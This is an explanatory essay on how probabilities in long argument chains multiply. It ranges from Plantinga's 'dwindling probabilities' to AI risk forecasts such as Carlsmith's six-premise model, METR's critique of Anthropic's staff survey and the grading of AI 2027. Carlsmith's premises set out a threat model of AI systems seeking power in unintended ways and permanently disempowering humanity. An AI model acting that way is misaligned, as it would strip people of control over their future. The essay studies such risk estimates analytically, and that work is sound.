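Philosophers of religion have argued about the same arithmetic for more than twenty years. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alvin Plantinga examined a historical argument for Christianity modelled on the work of the philosopher Richard Swinburne. It starts from the existence of God and adds that God would reveal something to humanity, that Jesus's teachings can sensibly be read as containing the Christian gospel, and that Jesus rose from the dead. The argument then claims that God endorsed the teachings by raising him, and that God keeps a church that teaches the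 gospel free from error. Plantinga gave these steps probabilities of around 0.8 or 0.9, which he considered generous, and multiplied them to get 0.35. He called the problem "dwindling probabilities".

Plantinga (2001), in *Rationality and public evidence*, concludes only that such arguments fail to make Christian belief more likely than not on evidence that believers and unbelievers share. He was not arguing that Christianity is false, and he thinks the belief can be rational without such arguments.

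Swinburne's *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* (2004) points out that the gospel could be true even if some intermediate steps were false, so 0.35 is a lower bound on its probability. Plantinga had acknowledged this by writing "equal to or greater than", but Swinburne thinks a reader could easily overlook the qualification after such a long discussion of the case in which every step is true.

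Swinburne also denies that a long chain of premises must have an improbable conclusion. Someone draws 90 widgets at random from a batch of 100 and finds that all 90 are red. A reasonable estimate of the probability that the whole batch is red might be 0.9. That conclusion is a chain of ten premises, one for each remaining widget, and their probabilities must average about 0.99 for the product to be 0.9. They can be that high because each red widget makes the next one more likely to be red. The number of premises alone is therefore a poor guide to the conclusion's probability, which also depends on how well the premises support each other.

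A further objection became the centre of a long exchange in the journal *Philosophia Christi*. Lydia McGrew (2018), summarising her and Timothy McGrew's case in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, says that Plantinga confused a prior probability with a posterior one. A prior probability is the probability of a claim before one considers a piece of evidence, and a posterior probability is its probability afterwards. Timothy McGrew started the exchange with *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004). Plantinga replied in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006), and the McGrews answered him in the same issue with *On the historical argument* (2006).

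Plantinga had treated the probability of God's existence on general background knowledge as an upper limit on the probability of any claim that depends on it. Lydia McGrew's *Pure philosophy of religion* (2010) gives the example of an agnostic who puts that probability at 0.5. The resurrection, as an act of God, can't be more probable than God's existence on the same evidence. But strong testimony for the resurrection would also be evidence that God exists, and could raise both probabilities well above 0.5. If the testimony were 100 times as likely if God exists as if he doesn't, it would raise the probability of God's existence from 0.5 to 0.99.

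Thomas Crisp, another philosopher, accepted the general point but doubted that the testimony is nearly that strong. At a ratio of 2 to 1, which he considered generous, a probability of 0.5 rises only to 0.67. McGrew replied that Crisp neglected how improbable the testimony would be if there were no God, and that he reached his result without examining the testimony in detail. Their disagreement is about the strength of particular evidence, which can't be resolved by the arithmetic of chains.

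The McGrews' objection also applies to arguments about AI. Suppose that someone gives the automation premise a probability of 0.2 and the other four premises 0.8 each, conditional on the earlier ones. The probability of the conjunction is then 0.08. Suppose a developer then publishes evidence that is 36 times as likely if the automation premise is true as if it is false. This raises the probability of that premise to 0.9. If the other four figures stay the same, the probability of the conjunction rises to 0.37, which is above the 0.2 that was its upper limit before the new evidence.

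Plantinga's arithmetic is still right for a fixed body of evidence. Given the same evidence, a conjunction can never be more probable than its least probable part. Every premise should therefore be judged on the same evidence. Someone who keeps an old probability for the automation premise but judges the later premises on new results will get a probability for the whole chain that no one should assign at any time.

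### Distributions in place of single numbers

Few people who assign a premise a probability of 0.8 would defend that number against 0.7 or 0.9. One response is to give each premise a range of probabilities and calculate the resulting range of products.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) applies this method to a puzzle in astronomy. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life at each should produce many civilisations, yet astronomers have found none. Estimates of the number of civilisations usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises. Researchers had mostly used a single best guess for each factor.

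To show why this misleads, Sandberg and colleagues give a toy example with nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints, 0.1 each, gives a one-in-a-billion chance of intelligent life at any star. With 100 billion stars, the expected number of inhabited ones is 100, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10^44. If a computer instead repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product so small that intelligent life is unlikely even among 100 billion stars.

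For the Drake equation itself, they first drew each factor at random from published estimates. The mean number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy was 53 million, but the median was 100, and in 30% of draws the number was below one. When they instead used their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty, the mean was 27 million and the median 0.32. A small share of draws with enormous numbers pulled the mean up, while just over half gave fewer than one civilisation.

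*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by Bates, applied the method to AI. Bates entered it in a contest on the probability that an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe, run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. Forty-two people answered a survey with six questions based on Carlsmith's conditions. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, he took one respondent's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six answers together.

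About half of these simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Bates presents the geometric mean of the results, 1.6%, as the best estimate of the risk. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and low values pull it down sharply. The ordinary mean was still around 15%, close to the figure the averages had given.

For a single yes-or-no event, the ordinary mean is the probability to act on. Suppose that two worlds are equally likely, one with a 1% risk of catastrophe and the other with an 81% risk. Over many such cases, catastrophe would happen 41% of the time, which is the ordinary mean of the two risks. Their geometric mean is 9%. The geometric mean of the chances of avoiding catastrophe, 99% and 19%, is 43%. These two geometric means add up to only 52%, but the probabilities of catastrophe and of avoiding it must add up to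 100%. Bates concedes that one could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and prefers to emphasise the spread of the results. The spread is useful, but it doesn't show that the people who said 15% or 20% were overestimating the risk.

The galaxy is a different case because its 100 billion stars are all subject to the same unknown factors. If those factors are unfavourable, they are unfavourable everywhere, so the extra stars don't help. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale in AI. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of setting off an intelligence explosion. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 67%. If the 20% instead reflects doubt about whether an explosion is possible at all, so that either every developer would succeed or none would, that probability is only 20%. A common cause makes it more likely that several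 premises all hold, but less likely that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

A distribution can also show what would be worth finding out. Suppose that each of the five premises is equally likely to have a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. If the five uncertainties are independent, the mean of the product is 0.03, the same as for five premises at 0.5. But in half of the 32 possible combinations, three or more premises are at 0.1 and the product is below one in a thousand. In the one combination where all five are at 0.9, the product is 0.59, which accounts for more than half of the mean. Someone who learned early which combination was correct would rarely still believe that the probability was close to 3%.

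Bates therefore recommends spending more on learning whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and this recommendation holds even if the objection to the 1.6% figure is correct. One of the most informative questions in the survey was whether an AI that gained some power could go on to disempower humanity.

The method's greater weakness is that it assumes the answers to different questions are independent. Bates admits that it is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". It draws each answer from a different respondent, so it ignores any tendency for the same person to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. Sandberg and colleagues also treat their factors as uncorrelated. They tested two possible sources of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found only modest effects.

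The effect can be much larger in a short chain. If the five premises that might be 0.9 or 0.1 are either all 0.9 or all 0.1, the mean of the product rises from 0.03 to 0.30. Each premise still averages 0.5, so a survey that asked about the premises one at a time would give the same results whether or not they vary together.

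## Two opposite errors in judging long chains

People tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of premises when they judge it as a whole, but splitting it into stages and multiplying their probabilities can easily give an estimate that is too low. Psychologists have studied the first error since the 1970s. The second is best known from internet forums, where people who write about AI risk accuse each other of making it.

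### The conjunction fallacy

In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of two bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other paid out if they drew a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was about 48% (0.9 to the seventh power), compared with 50% for the first. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later explained this as anchoring, in which people start from the 90% and don't adjust far enough downward.

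In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman later showed that an added detail can make a claim seem more likely. They told 142 students about Linda, who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

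Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman added the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the first option, 57% still rated the second option as more probable. Misreading therefore seems to explain only part of the result.

They found a similar effect among professionals. In 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of whom worked as analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

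The invasion gives the suspension a cause, which makes it easier to imagine. People seem to judge a story partly by how well its events fit together, and an extra event can improve the fit while making the whole story less probable. A detailed account of how AI research comes to run itself, with dates and a named breakthrough, could persuade readers in the same way. If the account includes a route they had never considered, they would be right to raise their probability of an explosion, but that particular story still can't be more likely than an explosion of any kind.

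People make the error less often when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When people were asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did.

### Six stages of doom

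In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. New America's *Democracy's Revenge* recounts that Silver described "six stages of doom" the campaign would face, which were the crowded early months, closer scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the narrowing of the field, the race for delegates, and the party convention. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage, which makes the chance of surviving all six about 1.6%. He raised his estimate to about 5% in September, and according to Morris (2016) in *Fortune*, it was still only 12% or 13% in early January 2016, months before Trump won the nomination.

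Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes a passage where he divides the fallacy into three problems, which can occur separately.

One error is failing to condition on the earlier stages. To judge the delegate race, Silver needed to imagine a Trump who had already survived scrutiny and done well in the early states. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead imagined the Trump of August 2015. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 95% chance of surviving each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with a 45% chance of surviving each stage. He would then have had a 50% chance of surviving the first stage, as Silver thought, but an 86% chance of surviving the sixth if he reached it, since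 a candidate who survives five stages is probably strong. His chance of surviving all six would have been 8%. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should condition on earlier stages revise their beliefs too little when they only imagine a surprise.

People also avoid probabilities near 1, because 0.97 can sound overconfident where 0.8 sounds reasonable. A single cautious figure makes little difference, but if the evidence supports 0.95 for each of six stages, using 0.8 instead lowers the product from 0.74 to 0.26. A person who wants a low answer can therefore get one by listing more stages.

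The remaining problem is treating optional stages as required, which ignores other ways the conclusion could come true. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case, since a candidate could hardly win the nomination without getting through the whole campaign.

Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, because one in fifty candidates with a 2% chance should win. Silver's own review, which *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes, is better evidence. He concluded that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Raising the probability of each of the six stages from 50% to 70% gives about 12%.

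It is less clear that the stages caused the error. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver also admitted his early forecasts had not come from a statistical model. The poll analyst Wang (2016) argues in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* that the data had long pointed clearly to Trump and that Silver went beyond them. If so, a forecaster who ignored the same data could have made the same mistake with a single direct guess.

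### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that someone can later revive them. Kaufman had listed many things that could go wrong and given each a probability, and Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

Kaufman replies that he did condition on the earlier steps. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating a revived person would be too expensive, because a society able to attempt it would probably have very cheap computers. He also looked for alternative routes but found none that seemed likely enough to matter. He concedes that people struggle to fully absorb a surprise they have only imagined, and that his first version included too many vague "other" categories, which together gave a 75% chance of failure. He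 denies having wanted a low answer, saying that he had hoped cryonics would work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

Kaufman also defends the method in general, arguing that thinking through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's plans to go more smoothly than they do. Businesses often estimate what share of potential customers will buy something by multiplying the shares that complete each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share. But a business can measure each step on many customers, while nobody has a record of past intelligence explosions from which to estimate the probabilities of the five premises. Kaufman's stronger point is that two examples can't show whether splitting usually helps or harms a forecast.

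Some people have used the fallacy's name to dismiss any argument that multiplies probabilities. A LessWrong commenter jokingly called this the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The rule is a theorem, so anyone who objects to a product has to identify a wrong factor, an unnecessary stage, or a missing route to the conclusion.

### Carlsmith's six premises

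The best-known dispute of this kind about AI concerns Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith considers AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He gives a probability for each of six premises about what will happen by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true.

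| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
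| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 5% is his estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, loosely defined as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. It is not an estimate of the probability of an intelligence explosion. An explosion might end well, and the catastrophe he describes could happen without one. He pays little attention to recursive self-improvement, and he discusses the automation of AI development mainly because rapid progress would leave people less time to correct mistakes.

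He also warns readers not to rely on the exact figure. Low and high estimates for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who try to seem reasonably uncertain will give each stage a probability of around one half. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.5%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate lies between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

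Soares also tested himself on a three-premise version of the argument. He gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for all six premises multiplied to 69%. Both versions have the same conclusion, so at least one of these results was wrong. He thinks even 77% is probably too low.

The test also shows that the number of premises explains little of Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith. Splitting the argument into more premises changed Soares's answer by 8 percentage points, while the two men's answers to the three-premise version are 72 points apart. They disagree much more about how hard it will be to make AI safe and how well society would respond to early failures. Soares could reply that Carlsmith's answers to those questions are too close to the middle, but he would need evidence about AI to show it.

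### Fewer premises and hidden ones

Carlsmith had already mentioned in his report that people may revise their probabilities too little when they assume earlier premises are true, that adding premises may lower the final probability, and that the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false. For the last reason, he calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

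Carlsmith's main defence is that using few premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to be true. Bar-Hillel's participants overrated a conjunction in their bets even when they knew every probability in it, which shows that this danger is real. Carlsmith also argues that a possible bias in one method doesn't make another method better.

Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument with three premises. He gives 65% for building the systems, 35% for the difficulty of making them safe, and 20% for a catastrophe if the first two premises hold. The product is again about 5%. This agreement is not strong evidence against Soares's objection, because Carlsmith did not reach the three figures independently. He tried to make all his probabilities consistent, and he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so he doubts that the exercise does much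 to remove bias.

In his replies to Soares, printed alongside the *Comments*, Carlsmith argues that some claims really do have many parts. Someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should have to multiply the probabilities of those events. Other claims only appear to have many parts because one underlying fact decides most of them, and he suggests making that fact a premise. For example, if everything in a forecast of a Trump win depended on whether he was an effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the probability that he was, and then add the chance that he could win without being one.

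This is good advice for the five-premise chain, since several of its premises may share a cause. But people have to identify the common cause in advance, and Carlsmith found it hard to name one for his own argument. How easy it is to make AI safe seemed to him largely unrelated to when AI arrives or how well society responds, and one of his best candidates for a common cause was that Yudkowsky is right in general.

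### Lists of alternatives

The arithmetic can also push an estimate up. Someone who lists ten ways in which AI research might become automated by 2029, gives each a 10% chance and treats them as independent will get a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. As with the five developers, a shared cause could make the true probability much lower. People can get the answer they want by adding routes to raise the estimate or stages to lower it.

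Carlsmith's appendix contains such a list. To avoid always asking about doom, he restated the argument in positive terms. In this version, humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if nobody can build the systems, if making them safe isn't much harder, or if they don't disempower people on a catastrophic scale. The probability of avoiding it had to come to about 95%, since this is the same calculation in reverse. Soares points out that a list of alternatives pulls the answer towards the opposite extreme. If each of six alternatives has even odds given that the earlier ones fail, the probability that at least one holds is 63 in 64.

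Soares suggests also writing the rival conclusion, that humanity survives, as a chain. Survival might require at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take the problem seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he offers only as an illustration, would put survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that not all three conditions are required, since humanity might survive if, for example, less competent researchers solved an easy version of the problem. The exercise is still useful, because a person who finds both catastrophe and survival unlikely must have made a mistake in at least one of the chains.

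Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, takes this to an extreme. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing about a year as distant as 2093 gives each year a 99% chance of survival. The probability of disaster within the century is then 63%. Most people would consider 99% confident for a single year, but it can be far too low when there are a hundred stages.

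Harms was replying to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had estimated the risk of extinction or loss of control from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) at 2.6%. The blogger had assigned probabilities of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20% to five ways of avoiding disaster, each given that the previous ones failed. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy, but argued that he had conditioned properly and that people also err by not multiplying enough. Harms agrees that stages are sometimes useful but thinks the blogger's estimate still has all three problems. In particular, Harms objects to judging each step by general uncertainty about the future, because a conditional probability requires thinking about the specific world in which the earlier steps have happened.

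### Experiments on splitting questions

Laboratory studies give some idea of when splitting a question changes people's answers. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so a more detailed description of the same event can receive a higher probability. They asked students to estimate the probability of different causes for a randomly chosen death. Students who judged natural causes as a single category gave it an average of 58%. Others gave averages of 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

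Experts do this too. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked experienced mechanics and members of the public why a car might fail to start. The average probability given to causes other than the battery, fuel system or engine was 22% when the list grouped those causes together, and 44% when it named some of them, such as the starting and ignition systems. The mechanics must have known about these faults already, but they gave them less weight when the list didn't mention them.

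These results concern alternatives, but they are also relevant to chains because each required premise is another way for the conclusion to fail. Someone asked to consider five separate failures will probably give failure a higher total probability than someone asked only whether the argument fails. The experiments don't show which total is closer to the truth, since people can overlook real possibilities when a description is short and give each possibility too much weight when it is long.

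In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports evidence of the second problem in political forecasting. After experts had worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, they gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%, so at least some of those probabilities had to be too high.

In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong studied whether splitting a quantity into components makes estimates more accurate. They had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by estimating several components and multiplying them. Splitting helped with extreme and very uncertain quantities, which people may misjudge by a factor of ten or more, but often made estimates of other quantities worse. This is probably because errors in the components can partly cancel when a direct guess would be wildly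 wrong, but only add more error when a direct guess would be fairly good.

This provides limited support for splitting a forecast about AI. Such a forecast is uncertain, but it is a probability between 0 and 1, and these experiments used questions with known answers. Errors also cancel only if some estimates are too high and others too low. If a person avoids high probabilities at every stage, the estimates all err in the same direction, and multiplying them compounds the error.

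### Checks for a long chain

A reader who assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of the five premises for an intelligence explosion by the end of 2030 gets a product of 0.17. These figures are only an example, but the reader can test them in several ways.

It is most useful to start with the later premises. The reader should describe a world in which AI already does nearly all the research at a leading developer, including what made this possible, and only then judge how much faster progress would be. If the estimate is still 0.7, the reader may not have taken the assumption seriously. The estimate could also fall. For the continuation premise, for example, a backlash might lower it.

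Next, the reader can estimate neighbouring premises together. Two premises at 0.7 each multiply to 0.49. If the reader thinks there is a 0.6 chance that AI both automates the research and makes it several times faster, the figures are inconsistent and at least one must change. Splitting a premise should also leave the total unchanged. If a premise at 0.7 is split into three steps, they need to average about 0.89, and a reader who won't go that high for any of them shouldn't trust the longer chain.

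The reader should also add the probability that the target claim comes true even though a premise is false.

Finally, the reader can write a chain for the opposite conclusion, that no such year occurs by the end of 2030, using only conditions that this conclusion requires. If that chain comes to 0.3 and the original total is 0.2, half of the probability is unaccounted for. The missing half must come from figures that are too low or from routes that neither chain includes.

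## How to state a premise so that evidence can count against it

A person's probabilities for the five premises can be consistent with each other and still be badly wrong. Only evidence can correct them, and it does so best when the person has decided in advance what to expect if a premise is true and if it is false.

### Evidence against a probability

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it, as one black swan contradicts "all swans are white". No observation contradicts "AI will probably automate AI research by 2029" in the same way. Even if 2029 passes without automation, it could still have been probable, because improbable things sometimes happen.

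A result still counts against such a claim if it is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster gives the automation premise a probability of 0.6. An outside group then tests the best available AI system on real research tasks, and the system fails. The forecaster thinks the system had a 20% chance of failing if the premise is true, since it might still improve in time, and a 60% chance if the premise is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 to 3.

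To update, the forecaster converts the probability of 0.6 to odds of 3 to 2 and multiplies them by the ratio of 1/3, which gives odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 0.33. If each of the other four premises still has a probability of 0.8 given the premises before it, the probability that all five hold falls from 0.25 to 0.14. The probability of the target claim falls proportionally less, because the claim could come true in other ways. If it has a 0.1 chance of being true when at least one premise is false, its probability falls from 0.32 to 0.22.

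A test that can lower a probability must also be able to raise it. Success was 80% likely if the premise is true and 40% likely if it is false, so it would have raised the forecaster's probability from 60% to 75%. Someone who expects to become more doubtful after either result should already be more doubtful.

Two more failures with the same ratio would take the forecaster from 0.33 to 0.05, but only if each one is independent evidence. If all three groups used similar tasks, the later failures would add little. The forecaster also needs to choose the 20% and 60% before seeing any result. A forecaster who chooses them afterwards may be tempted to decide that a failure was just as likely whether the premise was true or false, which makes the ratio 1 to 1 and leaves the probability at 0.6.

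### Writing a test statement

A test statement is a premise rewritten to include a measure, a threshold, a date and a result that would count against it. It should also include who will judge the result. The annual State of AI Report does much of this for its forecasts. According to State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), each forecast has an event, a threshold and a deadline, and nobody edits the wording after publication. The team grades the forecasts itself and explains each verdict. Even so, of ten forecasts made in 2025, it graded two as hits, three as misses and five as "partials", a grade it tells readers to treat with suspicion.

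A forecast can look clear and still be ambiguous. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave an 80% chance that, by the end of the year, AI would match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or another video game of similar difficulty. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red, but it took about 112,000 steps. Whether that matches a ten-year-old depends on whether the standard is finishing the game or playing it efficiently.

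The claim "AI will soon be able to do an AI researcher's job" is vague, though narrower than the automation premise. One can turn it into a test statement as follows.

1. **Choose the job.** Researchers range from new graduates to heads of laboratories. The statement could concern entry-level researchers at a leading developer.
2. **Choose a measure.** An evaluator could take 50 tasks from the developer's unpublished projects, each about two weeks' work for such a researcher. An AI system and several newly hired researchers would do them with the same compute. Senior researchers would then decide which results they would use, without knowing who had produced them.
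3. **Set a threshold.** "Able to do" could mean that the judges accept the AI system's results at least 90% as often as the researchers' results.
4. **Set a date.** "Soon" could mean by the end of 2028.
5. **Decide who decides.** An outside evaluator should choose the tasks and be free to publish the outcome.
6. **Say what counts against the claim.** This could be a rate below 50% at the deadline. Anything from 50% to 90% would miss the threshold but be weaker evidence, and if nobody runs the test there is no result.

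The finished statement reads: "By the end of 2028, judges who don't know who did the work will accept an AI system's results on 50 unpublished two-week research tasks at least 90% as often as those of entry-level researchers at a leading developer. An outside evaluator will choose the tasks and publish the outcome, and a rate below 50% will count against the claim."

A more precise premise no longer means quite the same as the original claim. A system might do well on two-week tasks but poorly at a job that lasts for years. The forecaster can allow for this in the likelihood ratio by assuming that the system has a fair chance of passing the test even if the broader claim is false.

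In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives a more precise definition of the "powerful AI" that Anthropic expected by early 2027, and puts the chance of it arriving by then at around 6%. Redwood also wishes that Anthropic had predicted the steps along the way, which would have let people check the forecast before the deadline.

### Anthropic's staff survey

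In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Scores on most of its tests of the model's ability to work alone were so near the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low.

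METR judged this evidence inadequate in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which an employee would have chosen whether they put the chance at 45% or 1%. Unanimous answers of "unlikely" would therefore be about as likely if the risk were considerable as if it were negligible, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

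The answers were not unanimous at first, because five employees chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so any corrections were likely to lower the apparent risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

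The wording may also have influenced employees' answers. The survey's introduction described it as a main input for ruling a dangerous level of capability in or out, and the crucial question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubts that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, having run randomised trials on the subject.

METR also objected to the threshold. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that progress could speed up enormously if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. A model's inability to fully automate research doesn't rule out that kind of speed-up.

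METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a risky field. For future surveys, it recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a space for any percentage. It also suggested tracking research spending and the efficiency of algorithms, which might give an earlier warning.

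### Deadlines and conditions

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. None was built, but that didn't refute his argument, because the argument doesn't include a date. Anyone who defends an undated claim can always reply that the predicted event hasn't happened yet.

When a premise has a deadline, evidence against it can start to accumulate before that date. Suppose that at the start of 2026, someone gives an event a 0.6 chance of happening by the end of 2030 and considers each of the five years equally likely. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the chance that it will happen by the deadline has fallen to 0.38.

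Conditional premises are harder to test. The question "If AI automates AI research by the end of 2028, will progress be at least three times faster within a year?" is void if the automation doesn't happen by then, and no one learns whether a forecast of 0.9 was better than one of 0.1. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, ran into this problem when grading Aschenbrenner's predictions. It marked the prediction that AI would do a researcher's work by 2027 as "open" and the prediction of an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 as "pending".

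A partial remedy is to ask about a condition that is more likely to be met, such as AI doing half of the research. The answer would be less informative, because the half that people still do might limit progress.

A forecast can also have a condition that its readers don't notice. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that they had not been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supporting documents implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. They have now decided to forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

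This separates the technical premises from the continuation premise, but it also makes a missed date harder to interpret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. If companies do slow down and a predicted date passes, forecasters can blame the slowdown even if their critics think the forecast was wrong. To avoid this dispute, the two sides would have to agree beforehand how large a slowdown would void the forecast.

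### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues tried to make *AI 2027* (2025) as concrete and quantitative as possible because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Co-author Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one can be worth writing even if it is unlikely, because it contains specific hypotheses.

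In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantitative prediction a pace, where 100% means events moved as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. It puts the overall pace at about 65%. The table gives some of the individual results.

| Subject | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
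| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which grew mostly as expected. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group considers compute less central than what AI can do with it, so it averaged by category instead, which gave between 58% and 66%.

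Some scores also depend on what the outcome is compared with. The length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew at 104% of the pace in one of the group's 2025 forecasts, but at 66% of the pace in a graph the group had published, which contained an error. The estimated uplift from AI in software research was well behind schedule. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, not their estimate of how fast the uplift was growing.

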